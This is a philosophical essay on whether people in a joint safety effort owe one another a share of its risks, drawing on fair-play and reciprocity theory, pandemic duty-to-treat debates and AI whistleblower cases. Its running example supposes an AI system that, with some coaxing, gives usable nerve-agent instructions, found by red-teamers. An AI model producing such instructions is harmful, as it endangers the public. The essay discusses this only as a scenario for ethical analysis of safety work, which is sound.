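# Whether participants in a joint safety effort owe each other a share of its risks

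## The question, the people involved and the risks they run

When several people or organisations work to prevent a common danger, the risks of the work seldom fall evenly. For example, a few nurses staff the infectious ward, or one engineer signs the report that stops a launch. Moral philosophers, public health ethicists and lawyers have asked whether the others owe it to those who face more of the risk to take on part of it, or to cover part of the loss if things go badly. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where relatively few employees and outside testers look for dangerous faults in systems that many people use.

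Suppose that four evaluators at a consultancy test an AI system and find that, with a little coaxing, it gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The company that built the system, which is the consultancy's largest client, will delay the release only if a named evaluator vouches for the finding. One of the four, Ruth, signs. The four evaluators estimate that she has a one in five chance of losing her job over it, which would cost her a year's salary of $150,000.

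Ruth's case raises three separate questions. Does anyone owe her anything for the risk she is taking? If so, who owes it: her three colleagues, the consultancy, or the public that the report will make safer? And what form should it take: a turn at signing the next report, part of her lost salary, a good lawyer? Answering one settles little about the others. Someone could think that Ruth has a strong claim but only against her employer, or that her colleagues do owe her something, but only their testimony if the consultancy dismisses her. Guidance for health workers in the COVID-19 pandemic agreed on reciprocity, the norm that people who receive a good should make a fitting and proportional return, but not on who should make it. In the British and Irish documents that *The Ethical Principles in Ethical Guidance Documents during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reviews, society must support those who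 carry a disproportionate burden, whereas *Principles for pandemics*, on guidance in England and Wales, gives employers as its example.

### Terms and parties

In a joint safety effort, several parties each do a part to prevent a danger that threatens them all or the public. A participant is anyone who does a part. In research ethics, as in McKee's *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), participants are instead the people whom researchers study. A beneficiary is anyone the effort makes safer, whether or not they take part, so Ruth is a beneficiary of her own report. Exposure is a participant's chance of personal loss because of their part in the effort.

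A person's exposure includes only the risks they run because of their part in the safety work. Ruth could die in a nerve-agent attack like anyone else in her city, but that risk isn't part of her exposure, because she would run it even if she had never tested anything. Real disputes can depend on the same distinction. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers. The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, as Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI attributes the dismissals to violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement that appears in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If the researchers are right, the risk of losing their jobs was part of their exposure. If the company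 is right, they were dismissed for misconduct, and no argument about sharing the risks of safety work obviously applies to them.

The AI participants fall into four main groups. Developers are the companies that train and release advanced AI models. They are odd participants because they make the source of the danger and also do much of the work of containing it. Safety researchers, who work both inside and outside these companies, study how to keep such models from causing harm. Red-teamers test a system by trying to make it behave harmfully, as Ruth and her colleagues did. Whistleblowers are insiders who report a danger or wrongdoing to people who can act on it. One person can take on several of these roles. For example, if the client ignores the report and Ruth takes it to a regulator, she becomes a whistleblower.

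California law defines some of these terms more narrowly. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Legislature's *CA SB53* requires large developers to give "covered" employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers on that scale. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the term includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a fault while doing other work and reports it may therefore be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense but not be covered by the statute.

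### Kinds of risk, and which of them others can take over

Participants can lose their health, income or career, or become legally liable, and companies can lose their competitive position. Sharing works differently for each of these risks, partly because a person can take on either someone else's task, along with its chance of harm, or the loss once the harm has happened. For example, a colleague could sign in Ruth's place, or could pay her rent after she has signed.

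Health risks are much easier to share than the harm that results from them. A colleague can take over a nurse's night shift and the chance of infection that goes with it, but once the nurse is ill, others can only cover her treatment and wages. This is a reason to put reducing the risk first, and the measures that *Principles for pandemics* mentions are protective equipment and training in its use. Red-teaming raises a similar problem. McKee asks what protections developers should offer people they assign to review disturbing or toxic content, and someone who spends months drawing such material out of a model is in much the same position. Rotation spreads the hours but does not relieve distress that someone has already suffered.

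Lost income is the easiest loss to transfer, because money can replace it. Page and Heyward (2017), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, borrow a distinction from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Means-replacing compensation gives people what they need to pursue the same ends as before, as when a fund buys a farmer new livestock after a storm. Ends-displacing compensation leaves them as well off overall, but pursuing different ends. A year's salary from her colleagues would come close to means-replacing compensation for Ruth, as far as her household bills are concerned.

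Ruth's career is different, because she may value the work for itself. Page and Heyward give retraining for a person forced out of a valued occupation by persistent drought as an example of ends-displacing compensation. They rank this kind below the other because it helps people to change their lives when they wanted to carry on with them. If no testing firm will hire Ruth again, her colleagues can see her through a course in accountancy. She may end up content, but they will not have given her back what she lost. Some career losses are less severe. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a former engineer who is suing Elon Musk's AI company over his dismissal. He now heads a think tank on AI safety, so he seems to have stayed in the field despite losing his job. For the most serious losses, neither kind of compensation is enough.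 Page and Heyward give the example of an ancestral burial site, and suggest public apology and commemoration where payment fails. A participant's death is surely another such loss.

Only part of legal liability can be shared. An indemnity, which is an undertaking to make good the losses someone suffers in doing a task, moves damages and lawyers' fees to whoever gives it, but a prison sentence stays with the person who receives it. Sometimes the party that creates the liability can remove it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research on their models, which leaves independent testers facing account bans or even legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, which would give such research the kind of protection that outside testers already have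 in cybersecurity. The report describes this as a way to "indemnify" the research, but it could cost less than an indemnity, because if the developer gives up its own claim against the tester, nobody has to pay damages or fees for that claim.

Companies in particular risk losing ground to competitors. A developer that holds back a model for three months to repair a fault may lose customers to a rival that does not wait. The rival could in principle pay the developer some of the revenue it gained, but the two would have trouble agreeing on how much, and a research lead is hard to give back at all. Each company risks less if all of them wait.

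### The chance beforehand and the loss afterwards

Ruth runs a risk on the day she signs, but she learns only later whether she suffers a loss, and in four cases out of five she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common senses of the word, two of which matter here. A risk can be the probability of an unwanted event, or it can be the event's expectation value, which is that probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity. Ruth's risk is 0.2 in the first sense and 0.2 × $150,000 = $30,000 in the second.

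The four evaluators could share this risk beforehand by drawing lots for who signs. Each would then have a 1/4 × 1/5, or one in twenty, chance of losing the job, and an expected loss of $7,500. Alternatively, Ruth could sign and the four could agree to split any loss equally. Each would lose $37,500 if the consultancy dismissed her, so the expected loss for each would be 0.2 × $37,500, which is again $7,500.

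By that measure the two arrangements are identical, but their results differ if the dismissal happens. The lottery leaves one person $150,000 poorer and the other three with no loss, while under the pool nobody loses more than a quarter of that. But the pool shares only the financial loss. Ruth alone bears the damage to her career, whereas the lottery would have put all four careers at equal risk.

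Philosophers disagree about which of these is the proper object of fairness. Expectation values are a poor guide on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death, which produces 0.9 expected deaths, with exposing each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance, which produces one. A rule that maximises expected utility picks the single person, who will probably die. Anyone who objects to that cares about how the chances are spread as well as their total. Even equal chances may not be enough. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that people who lose out in a social risk need a reason to accept the result, and that equal chances beforehand provide one only if the result could easily have gone the other way. A fair draw among the evaluators would seem to pass that test, but a "shared" risk that everyone knew would fall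 on the most junior of them would not.

Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, goes further and denies that fairness applies directly to the distribution of risks. He argues that equalising people's prospects has no worth in itself, and that only how their lives turn out matters. On this view, if Ruth keeps her job, there is no unfairness left to correct, though Eyal could count the year she spent sleeping badly and putting off a mortgage, since those are outcomes too. The usual formula in medical ethics covers both risk and harm. *Ethical considerations of the duty to care and physician safety* describes reciprocity as owing compensation or special consideration to those who "take additional risks or suffer harm". Whichever side is right about fairness, claims based on risk and claims based on harm need separate treatment, because a participant can run a large risk and suffer no loss.

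### Gratitude, charity and compensation for a wrong

Ruth's colleagues will probably be grateful to her, and they should be, but gratitude gives her much less than a claim to have the risk shared would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* describes the philosopher Christopher Wellman's argument that there are no obligations of gratitude, bad as ingratitude may be, because anyone who is owed something has standing to demand it, and no benefactor has standing to demand a return favour. Tony Manela replies that a benefactor can have an "imperfect right", which allows reproach but not demands. Ruth would want more than either of them allows. Before she signs, she would want to tell the others that they must cover part of her salary if necessary, and she would want to hold them to it afterwards. Some philosophers think that a benefactor who asks for a return spoils the favour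 by turning it into a loan, but stating a claim to shared risk in advance, with a figure, does not weaken the claim.

Charity responds to need, whatever caused it. Ruth's claim, if she has one, would be just as strong if she had a rich husband and needed no help. A neighbour who loses his job in the same week for unrelated reasons may need help badly, but he has no special claim on three evaluators he has never met.

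Compensation for a wrong is the hardest of these to distinguish from risk-sharing, since the payment can look exactly the same. Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, describes the function of compensation as righting what would otherwise be wrongful injuries. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, distinguishes two functions. When Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle, Anderson is harmed by losing the bicycle and also wronged, because Olsson has violated a right. A new bicycle makes up for the loss, but Hayenhjelm thinks the payment must also express regret to address the wrong. Now suppose everyone has agreed to a nuclear power plant and some people live beside it. The rest can compensate these neighbours for their greater risk without regretting the plant, because the payment redistributes a burden that nobody was wrong to create.

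Ruth's claim on her colleagues is the same kind as in the power-plant case. They have done nothing to her, and she can ask for their share without accusing them of anything. But if the consultancy dismisses her for signing, that is retaliation, a penalty for reporting a danger. She may then have two claims, one against the consultancy for the wrong and one against her colleagues for part of the loss. Any salary she recovers from the consultancy reduces the loss the four of them have to divide.

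## How taking a risk for a common good creates a debt

If Ruth has a claim on other people, it comes from the risk she took and from what they gained by it, since it depends neither on her being in need nor on anyone having wronged her. The argument for such a claim has four premises:

1. A runs a risk of personal loss to help produce a good.
2. Other people benefit from that good.
3. The risk is part of what the good costs to produce.
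4. People who benefit from a good that others produce at a cost to themselves owe those others a fair return.

It follows that those who benefit owe A a fair return for running the risk.

Ruth's risk is easy to identify, because there is a one in five chance that the consultancy will dismiss her. The benefit can be harder to see, because successful safety work often has no visible result. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, imagines a valley where farmers take turns standing guard against bandits. A farmer who watches all night and sees nobody has still benefited the others, because the bandits might have come. The same is true of an evaluator who tests a model for a month and finds no serious fault.

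Sometimes the effort fails altogether, as it would if Ruth's client released the model unchanged despite her report. Eskens (2023), in *Reciprocity, Inequality, and Unsuccessful Rescues*, thinks that if a stranger donates a kidney to you and the transplant doesn't work, you still owe the stranger something. On this account, an act of help can be exceptional enough to create a duty because of the size of the benefit, the helper's attitude or the helper's sacrifice, which includes any risk. A great deal of two of these can make up for a lack of the third. An evaluator who risks her job for strangers may therefore have a claim on them even if her report protects nobody. However, most philosophers who write about fair play assume that there is an actual benefit.

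Eskens admits that counting a risk as a cost is controversial when no harm comes of it. But most people would pay something to remove a one-in-five chance of losing their job, which suggests that the risk itself is a cost. Someone who agrees with Eyal that only outcomes matter could limit the argument to losses, so that those who benefit owe A a return only if the harm happens.

The remaining claim, that beneficiaries owe a fair return, is the moral part of the argument and needs the most defence. Philosophers have based it on fair play and on reciprocity.

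### Fair play

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart proposed the principle of fair play in 1955 as a source of obligation that requires no promise or consent. In his formulation, quoted in Simmons's *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979), people who restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise are entitled to "a similar submission" from everyone who has benefited from their doing so. This right belongs to the people who have done their part, regardless of who runs the enterprise, so if you have stood guard for a month, a neighbour who stays in bed instead of taking a turn wrongs you.

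The political philosopher John Rawls added some conditions in 1964. The scheme must be just, and everyone in it must gain from it. Each member makes some sacrifice, but free riding is possible because anyone who stops contributing still gets the benefit as long as nearly all the others continue. Rawls held that under those conditions, a person who has accepted the benefits has a duty to do their part.

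Rawls also assumed that such a scheme works only if nearly everyone cooperates, an assumption Simmons considers unnecessary. He describes a community that bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members watered. A member who waters in secret deprives nobody, but Simmons still thinks it unfair. Arneson disagrees, arguing that if complying would do nobody any good, there is nothing wrong with enjoying the benefit without complying. They would probably disagree less about risk, because a risk that one person refuses usually falls on someone else. When a farmer misses a night's guard, either another farmer takes his place or the valley goes unguarded.

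Fair play does not require everyone to carry the same burden. Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, points out that soldiers who die or are severely wounded bear far more than comrades with pleasant duties. He thinks these soldiers still had an obligation to serve, provided there were good reasons for giving each group its task and the assignments were fair. By that standard, Ruth cannot complain merely because she got the dangerous job, but she could if the consultancy always gave it to her. The principle therefore explains why people should take their turn better than it explains what the others should do for someone whose turn went badly.

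### Fitting and proportional returns

Reciprocity fills part of this gap. *What Is Reciprocity?* (Schmidtz, 2012) quotes the philosopher Lawrence Becker, who considers reciprocity a fundamental virtue and thinks its demands normally take precedence over many others. Becker also worked out in detail what counts as a proper return. *Reciprocity and Resources* (Fenton, 2021) explains that the return must be fitting, meaning that the recipient would see it both as a good and as a return for what they did. Ruth might like a better parking space, but she would hardly see it as a return for risking dismissal. A promise to pay her legal fees would qualify.

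The return must also be proportional, which for Becker means that the two sides make an equal marginal sacrifice. What each side gives up must matter as much to them, given what else they have, as the other side's sacrifice matters to the other side. The sacrifice includes everything a person forgoes, whether or not it has a price. The two benefits need not be equal, since otherwise someone whose report saved a thousand lives could claim something worth a thousand lives.

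Suppose only one person benefits from Ruth's report, and the value of having wealth *w* is log *w*. Losing an amount *x* then reduces that value by log *w* − log(*w* − *x*), which depends only on the fraction of wealth lost. If Ruth has $300,000, her expected loss of $30,000 is a tenth of it. Under equal marginal sacrifice, a beneficiary with $50,000 would owe her $5,000, and a beneficiary with $3 million would owe her $300,000. It seems right to ask less of the poorer person, but the richer one would be paying ten times Ruth's expected loss. Eskens avoids this result by usually requiring a return about as significant as the original help, and suggests equal marginal sacrifice only for beneficiaries who are much worse off than the person who helped them.

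Safety work usually benefits many people at once. For collective goods, Becker thinks the fitting return is to take part in the institution that produces the good, and that each person's fair share depends on how much they benefit and how much they are able to contribute. If a city of a million people divided Ruth's $30,000 equally, each person would owe three cents. People won't pay her three cents each, so any return from the public would have to come from a common fund, such as tax revenue.

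The philosopher Allen Buchanan worries about theories that base justice on reciprocity, because they seem to give nothing to people who cannot contribute, such as children and severely disabled people. Becker replies that reciprocity includes indirect returns through institutions that support everyone. The argument about risk doesn't need that reply, because even if beneficiaries owe Ruth something for her report, it doesn't follow that they owe nothing to people who have never written one.

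### Benefits nobody asked for

A more serious difficulty is that the people of Ruth's city never asked for the report. According to Becker's encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity* (1998), most philosophers think the norm of reciprocity is unproblematic only in fully voluntary transactions.

Robert Nozick gave the best-known example of the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Your neighbours find a public address system and assign each of the 365 adults in the neighbourhood, including you, one day a year to broadcast records, news and funny stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to take it, because you may have preferred all along to have neither the broadcasts nor the work. In his view, people cannot put you in their debt just by deciding to benefit you.

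Simmons thinks that part of the trouble is the size of the demand. If a fair share of the burden is proportional to the benefit, an occasional listener might owe an hour of broadcasting while the enthusiasts owe a day and a half. But he agrees with Nozick that a principle obliging every bystander who happens to benefit would be outrageous. He argues that people owe a share only if they accept the benefit rather than merely receive it. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the man has benefited but hasn't accepted anything. Jones, by contrast, votes against a new neighbourhood well, refuses to pay for it, and then fetches water from it every night. Simmons holds that Jones owes a share of the well's costs, even though he never consented to the scheme, because he went out of his way to take the water.

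Jones could have stayed at home, but many other benefits are what Simmons calls "open", which people cannot avoid without considerable inconvenience. A police patrol protects everyone on the street, for example, whereas a householder who wants the police to watch an empty house has to ask. Simmons allows that someone can accept an open benefit, but only by taking it willingly and knowingly. They have to understand that a cooperative scheme provides it and think it worth what they would have to contribute. He maintains this even when it conflicts with ordinary feelings about free riders. Willie enjoys the tidy gardens his neighbours maintain, but he would rather live somewhere ugly than give up his free time to help. According to Simmons, Willie owes no more than a salesman who works in the neighbourhood and enjoys the same view.

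Protection from a nerve-agent attack is an open benefit, and hardly anyone in Ruth's city knows about her report, so on Simmons's view the public owes her nothing. But her client is paying for the tests and will act on the findings, so it has accepted the benefit in any ordinary sense of the word. Even under a strict acceptance requirement, then, anyone who knowingly uses a participant's work owes that participant a debt.

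The obvious objection to the requirement is that it rewards ignorance and bad judgement. Song (2023), who defends the requirement in *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance*, discusses a resident who suspects that a neighbourhood watch has reduced crime but avoids reading its notices, in case knowing about it would oblige her to join. She still seems to owe the patrols something. Song argues that opponents have a worse problem, because it is hard to explain what makes something a benefit to a person without mentioning that the person wants it. That is plausible for extra security on a quiet street, which a homeowner with an expensive alarm system may not want, but much less plausible for not being poisoned, which is good for almost anyone on any theory of benefit.

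### Goods that people cannot refuse

Arneson rejects the acceptance requirement where a good is nonexcludable, meaning that its providers cannot easily keep it from anyone in the group. The farmers cannot guard the valley while leaving out one neighbour who refuses to help, and they usually cannot negotiate with every beneficiary before they start. If they could have negotiated but didn't bother, Arneson agrees with Nozick that the benefit is a gift. But where neither a bargain nor exclusion was possible, the neighbour could not choose whether to accept the benefit, and Arneson thinks it is a mistake to make the debt depend on such a choice.

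The point about gifts is a problem for Ruth because, although she cannot bargain with a city, she may be able to bargain with her employer. If she can bargain but signs without raising the matter, she may have made the consultancy a gift.

Some critics reply that a person who merely receives a benefit isn't taking advantage of anyone. Arneson answers that if a cash register springs open during a robbery and money lands in your lap, you do wrong by keeping it, although you did nothing to get it. The example shows that a passive recipient can do wrong, but it is less helpful for thinking about safety, because the money can be returned to the shopkeeper and a night without bandits can't be returned to anyone. Arneson suspects that the two sides may have reached "rock-bottom disagreement" about benefits that people can't avoid receiving.

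Klosko thinks Nozick's examples are persuasive largely because the goods in them are trivial, so he replaces the broadcasts with national defence. In his example, hostile rulers on every side of a small territory announce that they will massacre its people. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service, which one of them, A, would prefer to avoid. Like Nozick's listener, A receives a benefit without having sought it, but few people would say that A owes nothing. Klosko concludes that merely receiving a good can create an obligation if the good is indispensable to an acceptable life for everyone in the community, it is worth the burden of providing it, and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly. His examples of indispensable goods include physical security and protection from a hostile environment.

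The condition that benefits must obviously outweigh burdens excludes hopeless efforts. In 1836 a powerful Mexican army surrounded the defenders of the Alamo, who decided to resist and died. Klosko thinks the group could not have obliged a dissenter to join them, because success was so unlikely. The size of a danger is therefore not enough to create a debt. If instructions for making the nerve agent were already in every public library, keeping them out of one model would achieve little, and the public would owe little for it. Work that produces something people can do without fails a different condition, that the benefit be indispensable. A team that stops a model from telling rude jokes may have done something useful, but that doesn't put everyone who is spared the jokes in its debt.

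Koltonski (2016), in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefit Proviso Mistake*, objects that Klosko answers the wrong question. If a good is indispensable, others can be confident that a person benefits from it, whatever that person says, but this doesn't explain why benefiting creates a debt. Koltonski proposes that people owe a share of a scheme's burdens when they rely on it in pursuing their own plans, whether or not they come out ahead. He thinks this meets Nozick's concern for freedom because people who rely on a scheme in this way are exercising their own agency. But he also says that virtually nobody can avoid relying on services such as police and fire protection, and unavoidable reliance doesn't seem to respect people's freedom much better than an unavoidable benefit does.

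Koltonski is right that Klosko leaves something unexplained, but the defence example is strong evidence that there is a debt. Someone who denies the debt has to accept that A's neighbours could die protecting him and he would not owe them even a turn on guard. For goods that people could easily do without, Nozick and Simmons have the better case, and beneficiaries owe a return only if they chose to take the benefit.

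### Masks, ventilators and supermarket workers

Fenton, a bioethicist, applied the argument to what health workers could claim during the COVID-19 pandemic. She starts from Klosko's idea of an indispensable good and assumes that a working public health system is one. Even people who never see a doctor benefit from it, because any of them might need one and because the end of a pandemic depends partly on how well the system keeps working. She concludes that everyone owes a fitting and proportional return to the people who provide care. Since those people face more risk in a pandemic, the return should relate to that risk. Fenton considers two forms it could take.

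Protective equipment is a fitting return for the risk health workers take because they value it and it is relevant to the danger they face. Gold stars for coming to work would not be fitting. Fenton also considers protective equipment proportional, since a higher risk calls for more protection.

The second step is less convincing. Becker's test compares the sacrifices on the two sides, whereas Fenton compares the equipment with the risk. A set of masks and gowns costs each taxpayer very little, while the nurse who wears them may still catch the disease, so by Becker's test the equipment could easily be too small a return. The equipment also does more to reduce the burden of the work than to repay the nurse for carrying it. If a mask removed all the extra risk, there would be none left to repay. Providing protective equipment may fit better under fair play, as the part of the burden that everyone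 else can take on from a distance.

The other candidate is priority for a ventilator or an intensive care bed if the worker falls ill. The bioethicists Mark Aulisio and Thomas May defend it by comparing health workers to soldiers, and to the police and firefighters who received health benefits after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fenton replies that the whole community pays for those benefits through taxes, whereas only the other patients who need a ventilator would bear the burden of this priority. If a town of 100,000 people gives a nurse the last ventilator, another patient may die to settle a debt that all 100,000 owe. The return is therefore not proportional, and it may not be fitting either, since intensive care sometimes does a patient more harm than good. The objection also applies to much smaller returns. If the consultancy thanked Ruth by promoting her over a colleague who had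 earned the post, that colleague would bear the burden of the consultancy's debt.

Eskens gives a reason to think a third party may sometimes favour the person who took the risk. Anne is stuck on a track in front of a runaway trolley, and Claire has a 0.3 chance of stopping it in time. Beth, a stranger, has a 0.7 chance of pulling Anne clear, but if she fails she will be stuck in front of another trolley. Beth tries and fails. Claire then reaches the levers, but can save only Anne or Beth. If Claire tossed a coin, Beth would have accepted a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of death for Anne's sake. Eskens argues that Anne owes it to Beth to bear some risk in return, and that Claire may carry out this duty on Anne's behalf by giving Beth the better chance.

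Applied to a hospital, Eskens's argument supports at most a slight preference for a nurse over another patient who has benefited from the health system, and only where nothing else separates the two. Beth risked her life for Anne in particular, whereas the other patient has only a small share of a benefit that went to the whole town, and so presumably only a small share of the debt. Eskens also limits how much a beneficiary must give back. If a stranger lost both legs to a shark while saving you from drowning, you would not have to lose your own legs to save the stranger from a truck.

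Fenton considers two patients who are equally suitable for the last ventilator, one of them a health worker who caught the disease at work. Many people feel that the health worker should get it. Fenton then replaces the other patient with a supermarket worker who also caught the disease at work, and suspects that the feeling will weaken. Both workers ran an increased risk while providing something essential. If that is enough to create the debt, the community owes it to both.

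One response is that health workers provide a more valuable service. Fenton rejects this because bioethicists and clinicians have spent decades trying to keep judgements of social worth out of decisions about scarce treatment. Another response is to use different tests for protective equipment and ventilators. Anyone who runs an increased risk while providing an essential service would get protective equipment, but only those who have also accepted a duty to treat patients would get priority for ventilators. This would give the results many people want, but Fenton recognises that the narrower test no longer follows from reciprocity, because her account implies that everyone who provides an indispensable good is entitled to a return.

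The wider scope seems to be a problem only for people who wanted to single out doctors and nurses. *Point*, an article in favour of treatment priority, extends it to grocery workers and hospital cleaners who run similar risks, and denies it to clinicians who see patients only by video from home. That is surely the right way to apply the argument, whatever one thinks of priority itself, because the debt depends on what someone did and risked, and a job title is poor evidence of either. California's law may leave out the engineer because she found a fault while doing other work, but she can risk as much by reporting it as anyone on the safety team.

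Fenton allows one exception on ventilators. She thinks some priority for health workers is justified if, and only if, inadequate protective equipment left them at meaningfully higher risk than other people. This is hard to reconcile with her point about who bears the burden. If a hospital failed to buy masks, giving its staff priority would take the ventilator from the next patient in the queue, who is not to blame. The failure certainly increases what the hospital owes its staff, whatever its effect on their duty to keep working. The hospital should pay that debt itself, for example by covering the wages of staff who fall ill.

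### Two simpler explanations

Someone could agree with Fenton about masks without believing in debts of this kind. Perhaps people owe protection to anyone in danger, whether or not that person has helped them. Or perhaps protection is just a useful incentive, because nurses with good masks are more likely to come to work. All three explanations support giving nurses masks, so the example can't show which is right.

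Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, considers an explanation similar to the first. Simmons, John Horton and Leslie Green have all suggested that his examples depend on a natural duty to help provide essential goods and have little to do with fairness. Klosko replies by comparing two people who contribute nothing to a community's defence. The community protects Anne, but Ben lives outside the protected area. If the duty were simply to help provide defence for people who need it, the community would have the same complaint against both of them. Klosko thinks its complaint against Anne is obviously stronger. The comparison shows that receiving the benefit makes a difference, though Ben may still have a weaker duty.

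Klosko adds that people usually think of duties to help strangers as limited by how much the helper must sacrifice. Someone who lets a man drown in a swimming pool to keep her shoes dry deserves condemnation, but a passer-by may decline to enter a burning building that could collapse. Reciprocity can justify a larger demand, because the person who must make the sacrifice has already benefited from similar sacrifices by others. Under a general duty to protect people in danger, others might owe Ruth some free legal advice, but probably not a share of $150,000.

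The incentive explanation is easiest to test after the work is over. A nurse might work her last shift before retirement and fall ill the next day with a disease she caught on the ward, while a man of the same age catches the same disease at a party. Both need treatment, and a duty to help people in danger would treat them alike. The hospital no longer needs the nurse's work, so it gains nothing by doing more for her unless other staff hear about it. If it still owes her something that it doesn't owe him, such as the cost of her recovery, neither incentives nor the duty to help people in danger is enough to explain why.

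Incentives also favour people who need persuading. If Ruth would have signed the report anyway, the consultancy doesn't need to promise to cover her salary to get her signature, but it might have to promise this to a more reluctant colleague. Both would run the same risk for the same people, so it would be odd if Ruth were entitled to less because she was more willing.

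## Whether the debt falls on fellow participants

Ruth's three colleagues live in the same city, so if everyone who benefits from her report owes her something, they do too. But each colleague's equal share of the city's debt is three cents, and Ruth would expect more from people who ran the tests with her. Whether she is entitled to more depends on whether working alongside someone creates a separate debt. Writers on epidemics have suggested two reasons to think it does, and philosophers of joint action have suggested a third.

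### Refused risks land on someone else

In the 1980s some American health workers avoided treating people with HIV, so other staff had to care for those patients. Dwyer and Tsai write in *Developing the duty to treat* (2008) that the workers who did not accept a duty to treat "shifted a burden onto others". The same thing happens wherever a job has to be done and only a few people can do it. In *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, Finley (2021) imagines four friends who get fresh water from a trench that they dredge periodically. If one of them stops dredging, the other three have to do his share too.

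Extra dredging takes the friends some time and effort, but an extra shift on an infectious ward can kill a nurse. According to *On pandemics and the duty to care*, during the 2003 outbreak of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) some staff baulked at caring for infected patients, some SARS wards ran short of people, and hospitals permanently dismissed some of those who had failed to report for duty. A pandemic could cause much larger staff shortages. *Ethics, Pandemics, and the Duty to Treat* (Malm, May and colleagues, 2008) cites a 2005 survey in which almost half of the Maryland public health workers questioned said they would not come to work during a pandemic.

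Malm and colleagues also ask whether a duty to treat binds each worker individually or only the group. A duty that binds only the group is met once enough members do the work. If two nurses then stay at home and others cover for them, the patients are still treated and have no complaint, but the nurses who worked the extra nights do. A participant can therefore wrong colleagues without wronging the people the effort protects.

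Reid (2005), in *Diminishing Returns?*, gives a reason to take the nurses' complaint seriously. She argues that the duty of care comes from society's reflection on how to respond to an epidemic when everyone is vulnerable to disease, not from any special virtue of the health professions, and that it should not depend on the heroism of individual workers alone. If the nurses who stay were never specially obliged to be heroes, their willingness is a poor reason for letting them take all the risk.

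Ruth's colleagues can shift risk in the same way. If one of the four drops out of a draw for who signs, the chance of dismissal for each of the others rises from one in twenty to one in fifteen. If everyone but Ruth drops out, hers rises to one in five, four times what it was. A dentist across town can't affect her risk, because the client would never have accepted a dentist's signature.

This argument covers only people who could have done the task. If Ruth were the only one of the four who understood the chemistry, her colleagues would have shifted nothing onto her. The argument also assumes that someone had to sign. Ruth could have refused too, but then the client would have released the model. Any colleague who wanted the warning to go out was counting on her to sign.

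### When nobody refuses

Even when everyone is willing, most of the risk can fall on a few participants. The philosophers who defended a duty to treat during the HIV epidemic asked mainly how much risk a health worker had to accept. Dwyer and Tsai, who interviewed health workers in Taiwan about SARS, argue that this leaves out how the risk should be distributed. In the United States, the risk from HIV fell mostly on certain cities, on public hospitals within those cities, and on residents and nurses within those hospitals. The obvious remedy was for all professionals to do their share and for the shares to be more even.

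That remedy would have been disastrous for SARS, because sending patients to every clinic would have spread the disease. It made sense to gather them in a few hospitals, but this concentrated the risk on the staff there. Early evidence suggested that about 30% of cases were among health workers and that about 10% of all cases were fatal. Officials had to choose the hospitals, and administrators had to choose the wards and reassign staff to them. Dwyer and Tsai do not say what a fair assignment would be, but they think the people affected should help work it out, preferably well before an epidemic starts.

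Their point can be taken further. Suppose that the staff of ten hospitals all have a duty to treat SARS patients, and officials send every patient to one of the ten. The staff of the other nine haven't refused to treat anyone, but the tenth hospital's staff have relieved them of a duty they all shared. The tenth hospital's staff also protect the public, who never had that duty. The staff of the other nine therefore owe them something that the public doesn't, and should at least not add to their burden. A chief resident in a Taiwanese emergency department described calling two other hospitals when hers had no bed for a patient who probably had SARS. Both said they had no room, but she suspected that they did.

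The argument is weak where it assumes that everyone had a duty in the first place. Malm and colleagues examine five proposed grounds for a duty to treat, including consent, special training and professional oaths, and conclude that none currently supports the kind of duty a pandemic would require. *'Your country needs you'*, on assigning staff to high-risk roles during COVID-19, also doubts that health workers have a general, compulsory duty to treat when the danger to them is high. If they have no such duty, the tenth hospital has not relieved the others of one.

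The assumption is even harder to defend for most people who work in AI. Dwyer and Tsai start from the view that people take on duties along with a social role, as firefighters accept some danger when they join the fire service. Looking for dangerous faults isn't central to machine learning the way treating the sick is to medicine, and an engineer who spends her career making models faster isn't failing at her job. Evaluators such as Ruth are more like the firefighters. The comparison could come to fit other engineers too, because a society can change what it expects of a role.

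### Acting together

People who had no prior duty to do something may still owe each other something once they start doing it together. In the main example in Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), José and Marta are walking to the bank. If José stops halfway, Marta has the standing to demand that he go on and to rebuke him for stopping, which a bystander doesn't obviously have. José also can't call off the walk without fault unless Marta agrees. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which people create when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others and all of them know it. Because they created the commitment together, each can hold the others to it.

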